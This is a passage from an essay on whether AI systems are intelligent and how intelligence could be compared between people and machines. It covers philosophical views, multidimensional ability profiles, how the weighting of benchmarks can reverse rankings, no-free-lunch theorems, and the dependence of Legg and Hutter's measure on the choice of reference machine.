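An unsolved problem avoids the worry about familiar material, because there is no solution to leak. In November 2026 Alpöge, working with Claude, produced the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof is correct. This answers the sceptics who, in late 2025, could still ask why language models had produced trillions of words but not one correct new idea in any academic field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces that this model, too, has helped to solve long-open mathematical problems. The model also scored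 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level questions, but Gignac and Szodorai could reasonably ask what it had practised on before that test.

Proving an old conjecture is a novel goal by ordinary standards, so these results are evidence of intelligence in Gignac and Szodorai's sense. It is less clear how much of that intelligence is Claude's, because Alpöge is a professional mathematician and a joint proof does not show what Claude would have achieved alone. Human mathematicians also build proofs from known methods, so a sceptic who objects that Claude only recombined methods from papers in its training data would have to identify what human mathematicians do beyond that.

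In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people create explanations, and that they can in principle explain anything that has an explanation. He does not think this ability comes in degrees, so a program that gets better at imitating thought need not be getting any closer to it. His view gives the claim that AI systems have no intelligence at all a firmer basis than slow learning does, because a system could perform well and still lack this ability entirely.

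The Riemann proof does not settle whether Claude can explain things in Deutsch's sense. A computer can check 17 million lines of Lean without anyone learning why the theorem is true, and Deutsch asks whether Claude also came up with the reasons. But his view is hard to test, because he would not accept a list of successes as proof that a system can explain things. If no success could count in the system's favour, it would be equally hard to show that the system cannot explain things.

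### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks that AI has separated the ability to act successfully from intelligence. Until recently, people assumed that anything able to act successfully and learn from the results must have some intelligence. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, holds that language models do both but "do not think, reason or understand". He wrote that "we have liberated agency from intelligence." He regards AI as a new kind of agent because, unlike a sea wave, which also changes things, it can learn to change them differently. He has since defended the same position in a lecture, announced in Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, and suggests that people ask what kind of agent AI is instead of debating whether it "really" thinks.

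Floridi supports this partly by arguing that language models process the form of a text statistically, while people work with its meaning. He also points to mistakes. In early 2023 he asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and it failed to answer "Laura". He compares the models to lazy students who stitch an essay together from a dozen references without understanding much of them.

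The mistakes are the weaker part of Floridi's case. He expected developers to correct many of them, and if mistakes show a lack of understanding, correct answers should be evidence of understanding. He cannot easily accept that, because his main thesis is that success does not require intelligence. If so, success and failure are both poor evidence, and his case depends on whether statistical processing of text can amount to understanding. Floridi asserts that it cannot, but his short editorial does not show why. His comparison with lazy students also fits poorly with the claim of zero intelligence, because such students have some intelligence.

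*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, a reply to Floridi, nearly reverses his position. It denies that language models have no intelligence and questions whether they are agents. One reason to doubt their agency is that a person usually supervises what a model does. If the real agent is the person and the model together, that agent includes a human mind and so does not lack intelligence.

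### AI as a cultural technology

Floridi still compares AI with minds, as when he writes that a parrot's intelligence would be the envy of any AI. Others think the comparison itself is a mistake. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans proposed in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, March 2025) that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. In their view, large models let people use information that other people have gathered. Shalizi (2025) calls the models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

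Farrell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. That person is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers during training, even though they seem to be talking to a machine. Farrell and colleagues also compare models with market prices. The price of steel, for example, sums up an enormous amount of knowledge about production and demand. Buyers can use that knowledge without having it themselves and without supposing that the market understands steel.

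Farrell and colleagues contrast large models with intelligent agents such as people and animals, which perceive a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals. They accept that an artificial system might do this one day, since brains already do, but say that large models are no more agents of this kind than library card catalogues were. *AI as Social Technology*, which continues their work, calls it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

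If the word "intelligent" does not apply to a model, calling the model stupid is as wrong as calling it clever, and the phrase "zero intelligence" is misleading. A card catalogue, for example, does not belong in a ranking of minds, even in last place. For the same reason, supporters of this view cannot cite low test scores as evidence for it.

Farrell and colleagues predict that large models will be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones, and scores can test this. The prediction may still be true on average, but the results on ARC-AGI-2 and the mathematics of 2026 show that models can also succeed where the data contain no answer, which a catalogue cannot do. Markets do produce new solutions and would be a fairer comparison, which Farrell and colleagues also make.

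However, Chollet observed in 2019 that markets, companies and science as an institution fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence, because they achieve goals in many environments and adapt. He thought that people don't call them intelligent only because they are not similar enough to humans. Someone who agrees with him can accept that a model resembles a market and still call it intelligent. Farrell and colleagues would disagree, since they hold that large models are "fundamentally different from intelligent agents". But passing on other people's knowledge does not by itself rule out intelligence, since teachers also do it.

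## The view that intelligence has many dimensions and no single ranking

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that AI systems are intelligent but deny that they rank above or below people. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Legg and Hutter turned a similar definition into a single number, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel think nobody can do without making arbitrary choices.

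### Too many goals and environments

Every intelligent being succeeds in some environments and fails in others. People cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and in the deep sea or interstellar space nearly all their plans would fail. A language model on a server in the desert with no power supply would achieve nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that blaming the model for this would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming people for their poor skills in the sea. Anyone who ranks people and AI systems must therefore decide which goals and environments count.

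A tester could still try to give a system a single score by dividing mental work into types of task, deciding how much each type matters, measuring the system's performance on each and combining the results. The tester might also lower the total if the system is hopeless at something important. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this method Model X and imagine that it gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Even if every type counts equally, the result depends on how finely the tester divides a subject such as mathematics, and there is no correct way to divide it.

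Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that all these tasks depend on a single ability that testers could measure. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have aptitudes for specific kinds of mental work rather than one all-purpose mechanism. For example, seeing where things are in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't obviously the same kind of ability as solving verbal puzzles. This part of their case depends on evidence, because a single score loses much less information if people or systems that are good at one task tend to be good at the others.

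The argument is also stronger against exact scores than against all rankings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. If both Model X and Model Y give that result, some comparisons do not depend on the choice of model.

### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls some AI systems "savant systems". The name alludes to savant syndrome, in which a person with a cognitive or developmental disability has one or more extraordinary skills. A savant system is far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Schneider includes chatbots such as ChatGPT because they are much more general than a chess program but lack some abilities that nearly every adult has.

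Schneider is mainly concerned that many people expect AI to become indistinguishable from a normal person on ordinary mental tasks before it overtakes people. She points out that chatbots already surpass people in several ways, so developers would have to "dumb down" those skills to make a system that matched a normal person. People who are waiting for a humanlike AI as a warning of superintelligence might therefore never see one.

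Even if intelligence can be measured on a single scale, a system could pass through a human level overall without ever having a human mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain, where every hiker who reaches the top passes the three-quarter mark, but not necessarily by the same path. Unlike supporters of a single scale, they deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

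Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe how similar minds are instead of ranking them. A system has "familiar intelligence" to the degree that it thinks like us, and "strange intelligence" to the degree that it does not. It can be familiar outwardly, by behaving as we do, or inwardly, by using the same mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, measures only outward familiarity. In most respects a dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI the strangest intelligence people have met so far.

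They conclude that neither an obvious mistake nor a high IQ score is strong evidence about whether an AI system has general intelligence, which challenges both sceptics and enthusiasts. If AI is a strange intelligence, even a very capable system will sometimes fail at something obvious. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The same reasoning applies to an image classifier that takes a strawberry for a toy poodle, even though no person would make that mistake and it might seem to put the classifier far below us on a single scale. As for IQ scores, success on the puzzles may go with wider abilities in people, but that gives no reason to expect the same in a system that works differently.

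By this reasoning, neither the miscounted coffee mugs nor the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how intelligent a model is in general. The counting mistakes still matter to anyone who needs a model to count objects. Failures on many unrelated kinds of task would also be good evidence that a system is narrow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object only to drawing general conclusions from one task or a small range of tasks.

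### The supersized machines

A house is larger than a shoe, although size has many dimensions. On 1 April 2017, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) used this kind of comparison in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* to mock arguments against superhuman AI, offering seven joke proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. In one, they say that "human-level largeness" might mean height, volume or weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Since there are infinitely many such measures, they conclude that any future machine will surely be larger than people on some and smaller on others. They concede in a footnote that lamp posts already appear to exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

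Garfinkel and colleagues don't name an opponent, but their joke applies to an argument that the technology writer Kevin Kelly also made in 2017. He argued that intelligence is not a single dimension and that the phrase "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless.

The parody refutes that inference. A house exceeds a shoe in height, width, volume and weight, so we can call it bigger without deciding how much each dimension counts. Similarly, if an AI system matched or outperformed people on every task, Model X and Model Y might give it very different scores, but both would rank it at least level with people.

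The comparison also weakens a prediction by Chilson and Schwitzgebel. They expect people to keep some advantages over AI for as long as its architecture differs from ours, so they think a superintelligence better than us at virtually everything is less likely than a system with gaps. A crane is almost nothing like a human body, yet it is larger in every ordinary sense. A different architecture makes uneven abilities likely, but it does not guarantee that people will stay ahead at something.

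However, the parody does not show how to rank mixed cases. A lamp post is taller than a person but much thinner, so whether it is larger depends on the measure. Similarly, if a model could help prove the Riemann hypothesis but miscounted mugs, whether it was more intelligent than a person would depend on the tasks chosen. The fact that houses are larger than shoes does not help to settle such cases. Even the claim that a future system will be clearly more intelligent than people, as a house is clearly larger, requires a list of tasks. Bostrom defined superintelligence by performance in "virtually all domains of interest", so applying his definition requires specifying those domains.

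Some researchers now propose to describe intelligence as we describe size, by reporting several measurements separately. A removal firm wants to know the volume of a piano and an engineer wants to know its weight, so it makes sense to report both. People who work with size rarely need to know which of two objects is larger overall.

### How to measure an ability profile

An ability profile gives a separate level for each ability and no overall score. A list of benchmark results does not give these levels, because each result depends on how hard the questions were. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, use the high jump to explain the problem. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts, because the percentage doesn't show how high the bar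 was. Testers who want a profile therefore need to know how much of each ability each question requires.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for this purpose. Eleven measure how much a question demands abilities such as logical reasoning, and five measure how much it demands knowledge of particular fields. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long it takes, since either can make it harder. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with a description and examples of every level. For academic knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study.

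A single question can rate high on one scale and low on another. In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all the scales, after checking on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of five people. They then gave the questions to 15 language models. To find a model's level on one ability, they set aside every question that demanded more of some other ability, and worked out the share of correct answers at each remaining level. Finally, they fitted an S-shaped curve, which in its basic form is

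P = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a))).

Here P is the chance of a correct answer, d is the demand of the question, and k sets how steeply the chance falls as demand rises. The model's ability, a, is the level of demand at which it answers correctly half the time. For knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3.

Llama's ability score of 4.3 depends much less on the mix of easy and hard questions than its average does. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would bring this average below 40%. The share of correct answers at each difficulty level would stay the same, and so would the ability score.

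The ratings also help predict results on new questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate, from a question's ratings, how likely a particular model was to answer it correctly, then tested the program on benchmarks left out of its training. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of being answered correctly about 75% of the time, averaged over the 15 models. Someone who knew only the model's average score could only guess, and would be right half the time.

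### What profiles can compare

Two systems with ability profiles can be compared one ability at a time. If one scores at least as high as the other on every ability and higher on at least one, it ranks higher on that list of abilities without any need to weight them. If each system leads on some abilities, the profiles show which ones.

Prunty and colleagues profiled six models from Google and OpenAI with a battery of 19,535 questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average level, and its largest lead was in planning and simulating actions, where its level was 4.25 and the next model's was 2.37. But all six profiles had a similar shape. The models were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weak in planning and in reasoning about objects. Systems with similarly shaped profiles are fairly easy to rank. Human profiles may have a quite different shape, but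 Prunty and colleagues have only proposed making them.

They also found that their data determine the shape of a profile much better than its overall height. In their method, the chance of success depends on how far a system's abilities exceed the demands of the question, plus a constant. Raising all the abilities and lowering the constant by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, so they assumed that all the systems share one constant. When they tested the method on simulated systems whose true abilities they knew, the correlation between true and estimated overall level was 0.98 with this assumption and 0.12 without it. A ranking of average levels thus depends on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the scores, and ranking people against AI systems by this method would require the same assumption to hold for people.

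### The choices that remain

Someone still has to draw up the list of abilities. Prunty and colleagues began with 18 and dropped two, including attention, because the two AI models used to rate the questions gave conflicting ratings for those abilities. They then merged the other 16 into eight, because questions that required one ability in a group tended to require the others. A system could be ahead on all eight merged abilities but behind on one of the original 16. Zhou and colleagues have a different list, which they do not regard as final.

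The method also needs a rule for questions that demand several abilities. Strength in one ability may make up for weakness in another, or the weakest ability may decide the result. Prunty and colleagues note that someone with excellent spatial reasoning still cannot drive without remembering how to work the controls. They chose a rule between these extremes because it did well on simulated systems, but that does not show that it fits real systems.

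*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, describes a problem with how Zhou and colleagues' method handles questions that demand more than one ability. Suppose a question demands level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science, and a system has level 6 in formal science but level 1 in natural science. The system will probably fail because it knows too little natural science. But the method counts this as a failure in formal science and leaves the question out when measuring natural science. The method is therefore least reliable for systems with very uneven abilities, which most need a profile.

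Level 4 on one scale may also not be equivalent to level 4 on another. Zhou and colleagues designed their scales to be comparable, but Prunty and colleagues do not assume that theirs are. Their results are therefore better evidence for comparing different models on one ability, such as planning, than for comparing one model's abilities with each other, such as its memory and its planning.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to make the scales comparable by tying each level to the share of the world's population that would succeed. They use the formula

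L = −log_B(p),

where L is the level, p is the share of people who would answer correctly and B is a number that they estimate for each scale. If B is 10, one person in 1,000 can answer a question at level 3. If B is 3, one person in 27 can. After this adjustment, the knowledge of current AI systems stood higher relative to people than their other abilities did. But nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues had language models extrapolate from the results of existing tests. The Policy Lab's researchers consider this too fragile to rely on for now.

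They compared models with schoolchildren instead, using international results on 183 questions for 13- and 14-year-olds. By 2024, models had passed the level of a student in about the top fifth on all seven groups of abilities they could compare. Since then, at least one model has passed level 5 on every dimension. These models look more like the house than the lamp post, but only on a list limited to text. The coffee mugs were in a picture, so a system could lead on every ability in this list and still miscount the mugs.

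Google DeepMind's framework, set out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), covers more abilities, including perception, and measures each against people. Its ten faculties also include attention, learning, memory and social cognition. Legg, who once proposed a single scale for all agents, is a co-author. The team proposes giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system's level on each faculty would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms. The team has so far profiled only imaginary systems, and it reports large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention and social cognition.

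Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". By that standard, most people probably have significant weaknesses too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If the scores followed bell curves and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be one in 11. A system that beat the median on every faculty would therefore have a more even set of strengths than most adults, and calling it average would understate its abilities.

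A profile of abilities can still be reduced to a single score. *A Definition of AGI* sets out ten domains, based on a leading theory of human abilities, and combines the results into a percentage, where 100% is the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. Those figures depend on a decision about how much a weakness in long-term memory should count against a strength in knowledge.

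## How the weight given to each task decides who comes out ahead

Changing how much each task counts can reverse a ranking even if all the scores stay the same. In the following invented example, a machine and a person take four tests, each scored out of 100.

| Test | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 95 | 50 |
| Calculation | 99 | 45 |
| Counting objects in pictures | 40 | 95 |
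| Learning a new game | 30 | 90 |

The person wins by 70 to 66 if all four tests count equally, but the machine wins by 76.3 to 62.5 if recall and calculation count double. Both choices are reasonable. A firm that processes invoices might care most about recall and calculation, while a psychologist interested in fluid intelligence would want the new game to count for more.

The break-even point is the weighting at which the two sides draw. On recall and calculation together, the machine averages 97 and the person 47.5, so the machine leads by 49.5 points. On counting and learning, the person averages 92.5 and the machine 35, so the person leads by 57.5. Let w be the share of the total weight that recall and calculation carry, split equally between them, with the rest split equally between the other two tests. The totals are equal when

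49.5w = 57.5(1 − w),

which gives w = 57.5/107, or about 53.7%. Above that, the machine leads. Equal weights already put 50% on recall and calculation, so a tester who moved just four percentage points of weight to them would reverse the result.

### When no choice of weights can reverse the order

For any two systems A and B, A's lead in a weighted average is

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ),

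where each a is A's score on a task, each b is B's score and each w is the weight of the task. If A dominates B, none of the brackets is negative. Weights are never negative either, so the sum cannot be, and no weighting puts B ahead. If neither system dominates, each of them leads on at least one task, and a tester can put either one ahead by giving that task enough weight.

Some weighting favours the machine whenever it leads at any task, so it is more useful to know how extreme the weights would have to be. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) lists the scores of four AI models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 17, so it stays ahead under any weights. It also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on every benchmark except one coding test, where it scored 76.2% and GPT-5.1 scored 76.3%. If the other 16 benchmarks shared the remaining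 weight equally, the coding test would need more than 99% of the total for GPT-5.1 to come out ahead. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.1 is therefore almost as secure as its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, unlike the person's lead in the invented example, which is fragile.

### Weights hidden in the list of tasks

A tester can change the weights without mentioning them. Suppose someone adds a second recall test to the invented battery, and the machine and the person each repeat their score from the first. A plain average of the five tests then puts the machine ahead by 71.8 to 66, because recall now has two fifths of the weight. If the extra test had been another counting test, the person would have won by 75 to 60.8.

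*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues, measures progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) against a well-educated adult. The researchers had to decide which abilities to list separately. They took ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of a century of statistical work on human test scores, and gave each 10 points.

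| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (%) | 27 | 57 |

Three of the ten domains concern memory, so memory counts for 30% of the total score, while mathematics, a single domain, counts for 10%. Merging the three memory domains into one and weighting the resulting eight domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 65% and GPT-4's from 27% to about 29%. Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reason to keep the memory domains separate, since holding a list in mind, storing it for next week and retrieving it later are different abilities, and GPT-5 is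 better at some of them than at others. But a researcher could also split mathematics into arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, which would raise GPT-5's score because it has full marks in all five.

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no change of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The size of GPT-5's lead does depend on the weights. It is 30 percentage points overall, but would be 70 if only on-the-spot reasoning counted and zero if only speed did.

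The comparison with people also depends on a cap of 10 points per domain. GPT-5 already has all 10 in mathematics, so a later model could not raise its mathematics score even by proving the Riemann hypothesis. An adult with full marks in every domain can never score lower than an AI system, however far the system surpasses that adult in some domains. The scale suits a definition of AGI as matching people, but it cannot show whether a system that falls short in some domains is more intelligent than a person overall.

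### Whether strengths can make up for a zero

Both models score zero for storing long-term memories. The tests in this domain include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and summarising the end of a novel draft from the day before. In a plain average, a zero here takes 10 points off the total, and full marks in another domain would make up for it. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system could score 9 points for speed and none for memory storage, and asks whether a system that cannot retain new information between sessions is generally intelligent.

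Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the point. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and warn that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a form of "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine, in which the weakest parts limit the power. That comparison fits poorly with adding up the scores, because a car without a fuel pump does not run, however good its other parts are.

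Fourati keeps the equal weights and changes the averaging rule. The generalised mean of n scores is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p),

where the exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. For a system with scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean 30, the harmonic mean 18 and the lowest score 10.

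Fourati applied several of these rules to the ten domain scores, using an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5:

| Rule | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all p from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

Fourati prefers the last row, which combines lenient and strict rules. From the same scores in the ten domains, this measure puts GPT-5 less than a quarter of the way to AGI, while the ordinary average puts it more than halfway.

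GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% mostly reflects a technical choice. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage should have made its geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a millionth of full marks. Using a hundredth instead would have given GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 39%, and using a trillionth would have given it about 4%, though no test could tell these replacement scores apart. For the same reason, raising memory storage from 0 to 30% would lift GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 55%, while adding only 3 points to its ordinary average.

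Fourati supports the combined measure by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 18% for the Pro version and 10% for another, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence because a benchmark percentage depends on how hard its designers made the questions. If the puzzles had been harder or easier, the scores would no longer have been close, even with the same models.

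The averaging rule can also change which system comes first. On the 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1 has a higher ordinary average than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 against 42.3). The reversal is due to one test of finding things on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude scored 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads by either rule. In the invented example, switching to the geometric mean moves the break-even point from 53.7% to about 57.9%, so a tester who gave recall and calculation 55% of the weight could put either the machine or the person ahead by choosing the rule.

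Whether a strength should make up for a weakness depends on the work. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers compensate for missing long-term memory by giving a model a very long text to read each time, which works for a large document but not for a project that builds up over weeks. A model that scores zero for memory storage may fail badly at such a project and still answer an exam question just as well. The stricter rules also give odd results for people. Someone with a memory disorder who could store nothing new would have a geometric mean of zero, even if they could read, talk and reason well, but few people would conclude that they had no intelligence.

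### Equal weights for every possible problem

The computer scientist David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that every method is equally good when tested on every possible problem, with all problems counted equally. Testing this way therefore doesn't avoid these choices. His results and later ones like them are known as the "no free lunch" theorems.

Suppose a program has studied some labelled pictures and must now answer "yes" or "no" for three new ones. There are eight possible sets of correct answers. If all eight are equally likely whatever the program has seen, any guess about any picture is right in four cases and wrong in four. Every program therefore averages 50%, whether it studies the earlier pictures or ignores them.

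Scientists often choose between prediction methods by testing them on held-back data and using the one that does best. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, averaged over all possible problems, choosing the method that did worst would work just as well. Hardly anyone would do this, which suggests that scientists share some assumption about which problems the world contains. Wolpert observes that nobody has managed to state this assumption formally.

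The theorems do not show that people and AI systems are equally intelligent, because they do not imply that all problems are equally common. Wolpert uses equal weights as a mathematical tool and does not recommend them. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint examine search methods, which look for the best of many options. With equal weights, these methods tie only if shuffling the values of the options in any problem in a set always gives another problem in that set. Igel and Toussaint find that few sets of problems have this property and that practical ones probably do not.

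However, Wolpert warns that knowing some problems are more common than others does not show which method is better, because a favourite method might do badly on the common ones. Someone who wants to rank two methods has to know something about which problems are common and how well each method suits them.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real data are highly compressible, meaning that a short program can reproduce them, whereas nearly all of the data in the no free lunch theorems are patternless. They also rearranged tables of figures, including data on airline delays, as images, and neural networks designed for vision still learned to make useful predictions from them. Both GPT-3 and untrained language models assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated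 ones.

Dominitz and Manski saw no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more likely. Goldblum and colleagues partly answer them with evidence of simplicity, at least in the kinds of data that people collect. This simplicity also explains how one system can do well at many different tasks. But it does not supply exact weights, because "simple" means having a short program, and a program's length depends on the programming language.

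### How one environment can decide the score

Legg and Hutter's measure has this problem because each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. Hibbard (2009) proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the choice of reference machine, which runs the programs, can make almost the whole score depend on a single environment.

His short proof works for any environment, such as a game of chess against a particular opponent. It uses a reference machine that runs this environment when it receives the one-bit program "1" and requires ten zeros in front of every other program. The chess environment's program is one bit long, so its weight is 1/2. Every other program becomes at least ten bits longer, so all the other environments together have a weight of less than a thousandth. An agent's score is then half its result at chess plus a tiny remainder.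 Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter ranked below a simple learning program, would rank near the top.

Switching to Hibbard's machine still changes each weight by at most a fixed factor, but that factor can be enormous. If the shortest program for the chess environment took 1,001 bits on an ordinary machine, the switch would multiply the weight of chess by 2^1,000, a number with more than 300 digits.

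Hibbard also proved a no-free-lunch result for this kind of measure. He considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and showed that if all those with the same number of states get equal weight, every agent gets the same score, because past events don't help it predict future ones. He concluded that a useful measure must favour environments in which agents can learn from the past. Favouring short programs does this if the tester chooses the reference machine carefully. Hibbard suggested basing that machine on an ordinary programming language for numerical work.

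### How the best agent can come last

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved an even more damaging result about the measure Hutter had created with Legg. They studied AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for all the environments, and takes whichever action has the highest expected reward. The prior, like the weights in the measure, comes from a reference machine, and AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if both use the same machine.

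Leike and Hutter constructed a prior they call "dogmatic". They start with any policy that a computer could follow, such as always doing nothing, and describe an environment that enforces it. While the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves like the usual mixture of all environments. Once the agent deviates, it never receives any reward again, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. They then choose a reference machine that gives the enforcing environment nearly all the probability, say 99%, and leaves the rest for the usual mixture.

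With this prior, disobeying has a 99% chance of ending all reward and at most a 1% chance of earning the maximum of 1, so its expected reward is at most 0.01. If following the policy has a higher expected reward than that, AIXI follows it. AIXI cannot correct the mistake through experience, because it never disobeys, and without disobeying it cannot tell the enforcing environment from the usual mixture.

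To lower AIXI's score, Leike and Hutter choose a policy that scores close to the minimum on the original measure. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that policy copies it long enough to score close to the minimum too. Alternatively, they keep AIXI unchanged and change the measure, giving nearly all the weight to an environment that permanently punishes AIXI's first action and rewards any other first action. AIXI then scores almost 0, and many other agents score almost 1.

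The same method can give a poor agent a high score. If the measure uses a dogmatic reference machine, the agent with the highest score follows the chosen policy almost exactly. An agent that always follows the policy must therefore score close to the maximum. This works for every policy a computer can carry out, so on some version of the measure, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

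A ranking would hold under any weights if one agent dominated the other, but Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Two agents that earn different rewards must act differently in some situation. One environment leads both agents to that situation, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and gives the second nothing, while another environment does the reverse. Even a superintelligence would therefore lose to a very simple program in some environment, though it could still dominate people on every task that anyone cares about.

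### Whether the results depend on contrived machines

A supporter of Legg and Hutter's measure can reply that nobody would choose a reference machine with a threat of hell built into it. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural without first deciding which agents should win.

The researcher Markus Müller tried to work out how much each machine should count from how easily the machines can imitate one another. He supposed that one machine turns into another at random, more often when it needs only a short program to imitate the other. If this process had settled into stable proportions, they would have given the weight of each machine, but he found that no stable proportions exist.

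Another possibility is to allow only machines that can imitate some ordinary machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. This would rule out machines with very complicated biases. But someone has to choose the ordinary machine, and the rule does little to exclude machines with a simple dogma. In the 99% example, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the program has to describe both the ordinary machine and the policy, but "do nothing" has a very short description.

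Even sensible machines favour different abilities. Legg and Joel Veness discussed this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), where they turned the measure into a practical test. A machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly. One resembling Prolog, a language for logical rules, would favour environments with a logical structure. A somewhat more complex machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Legg and Veness expected the choice of machine to matter, but not enough to prevent a useful test.

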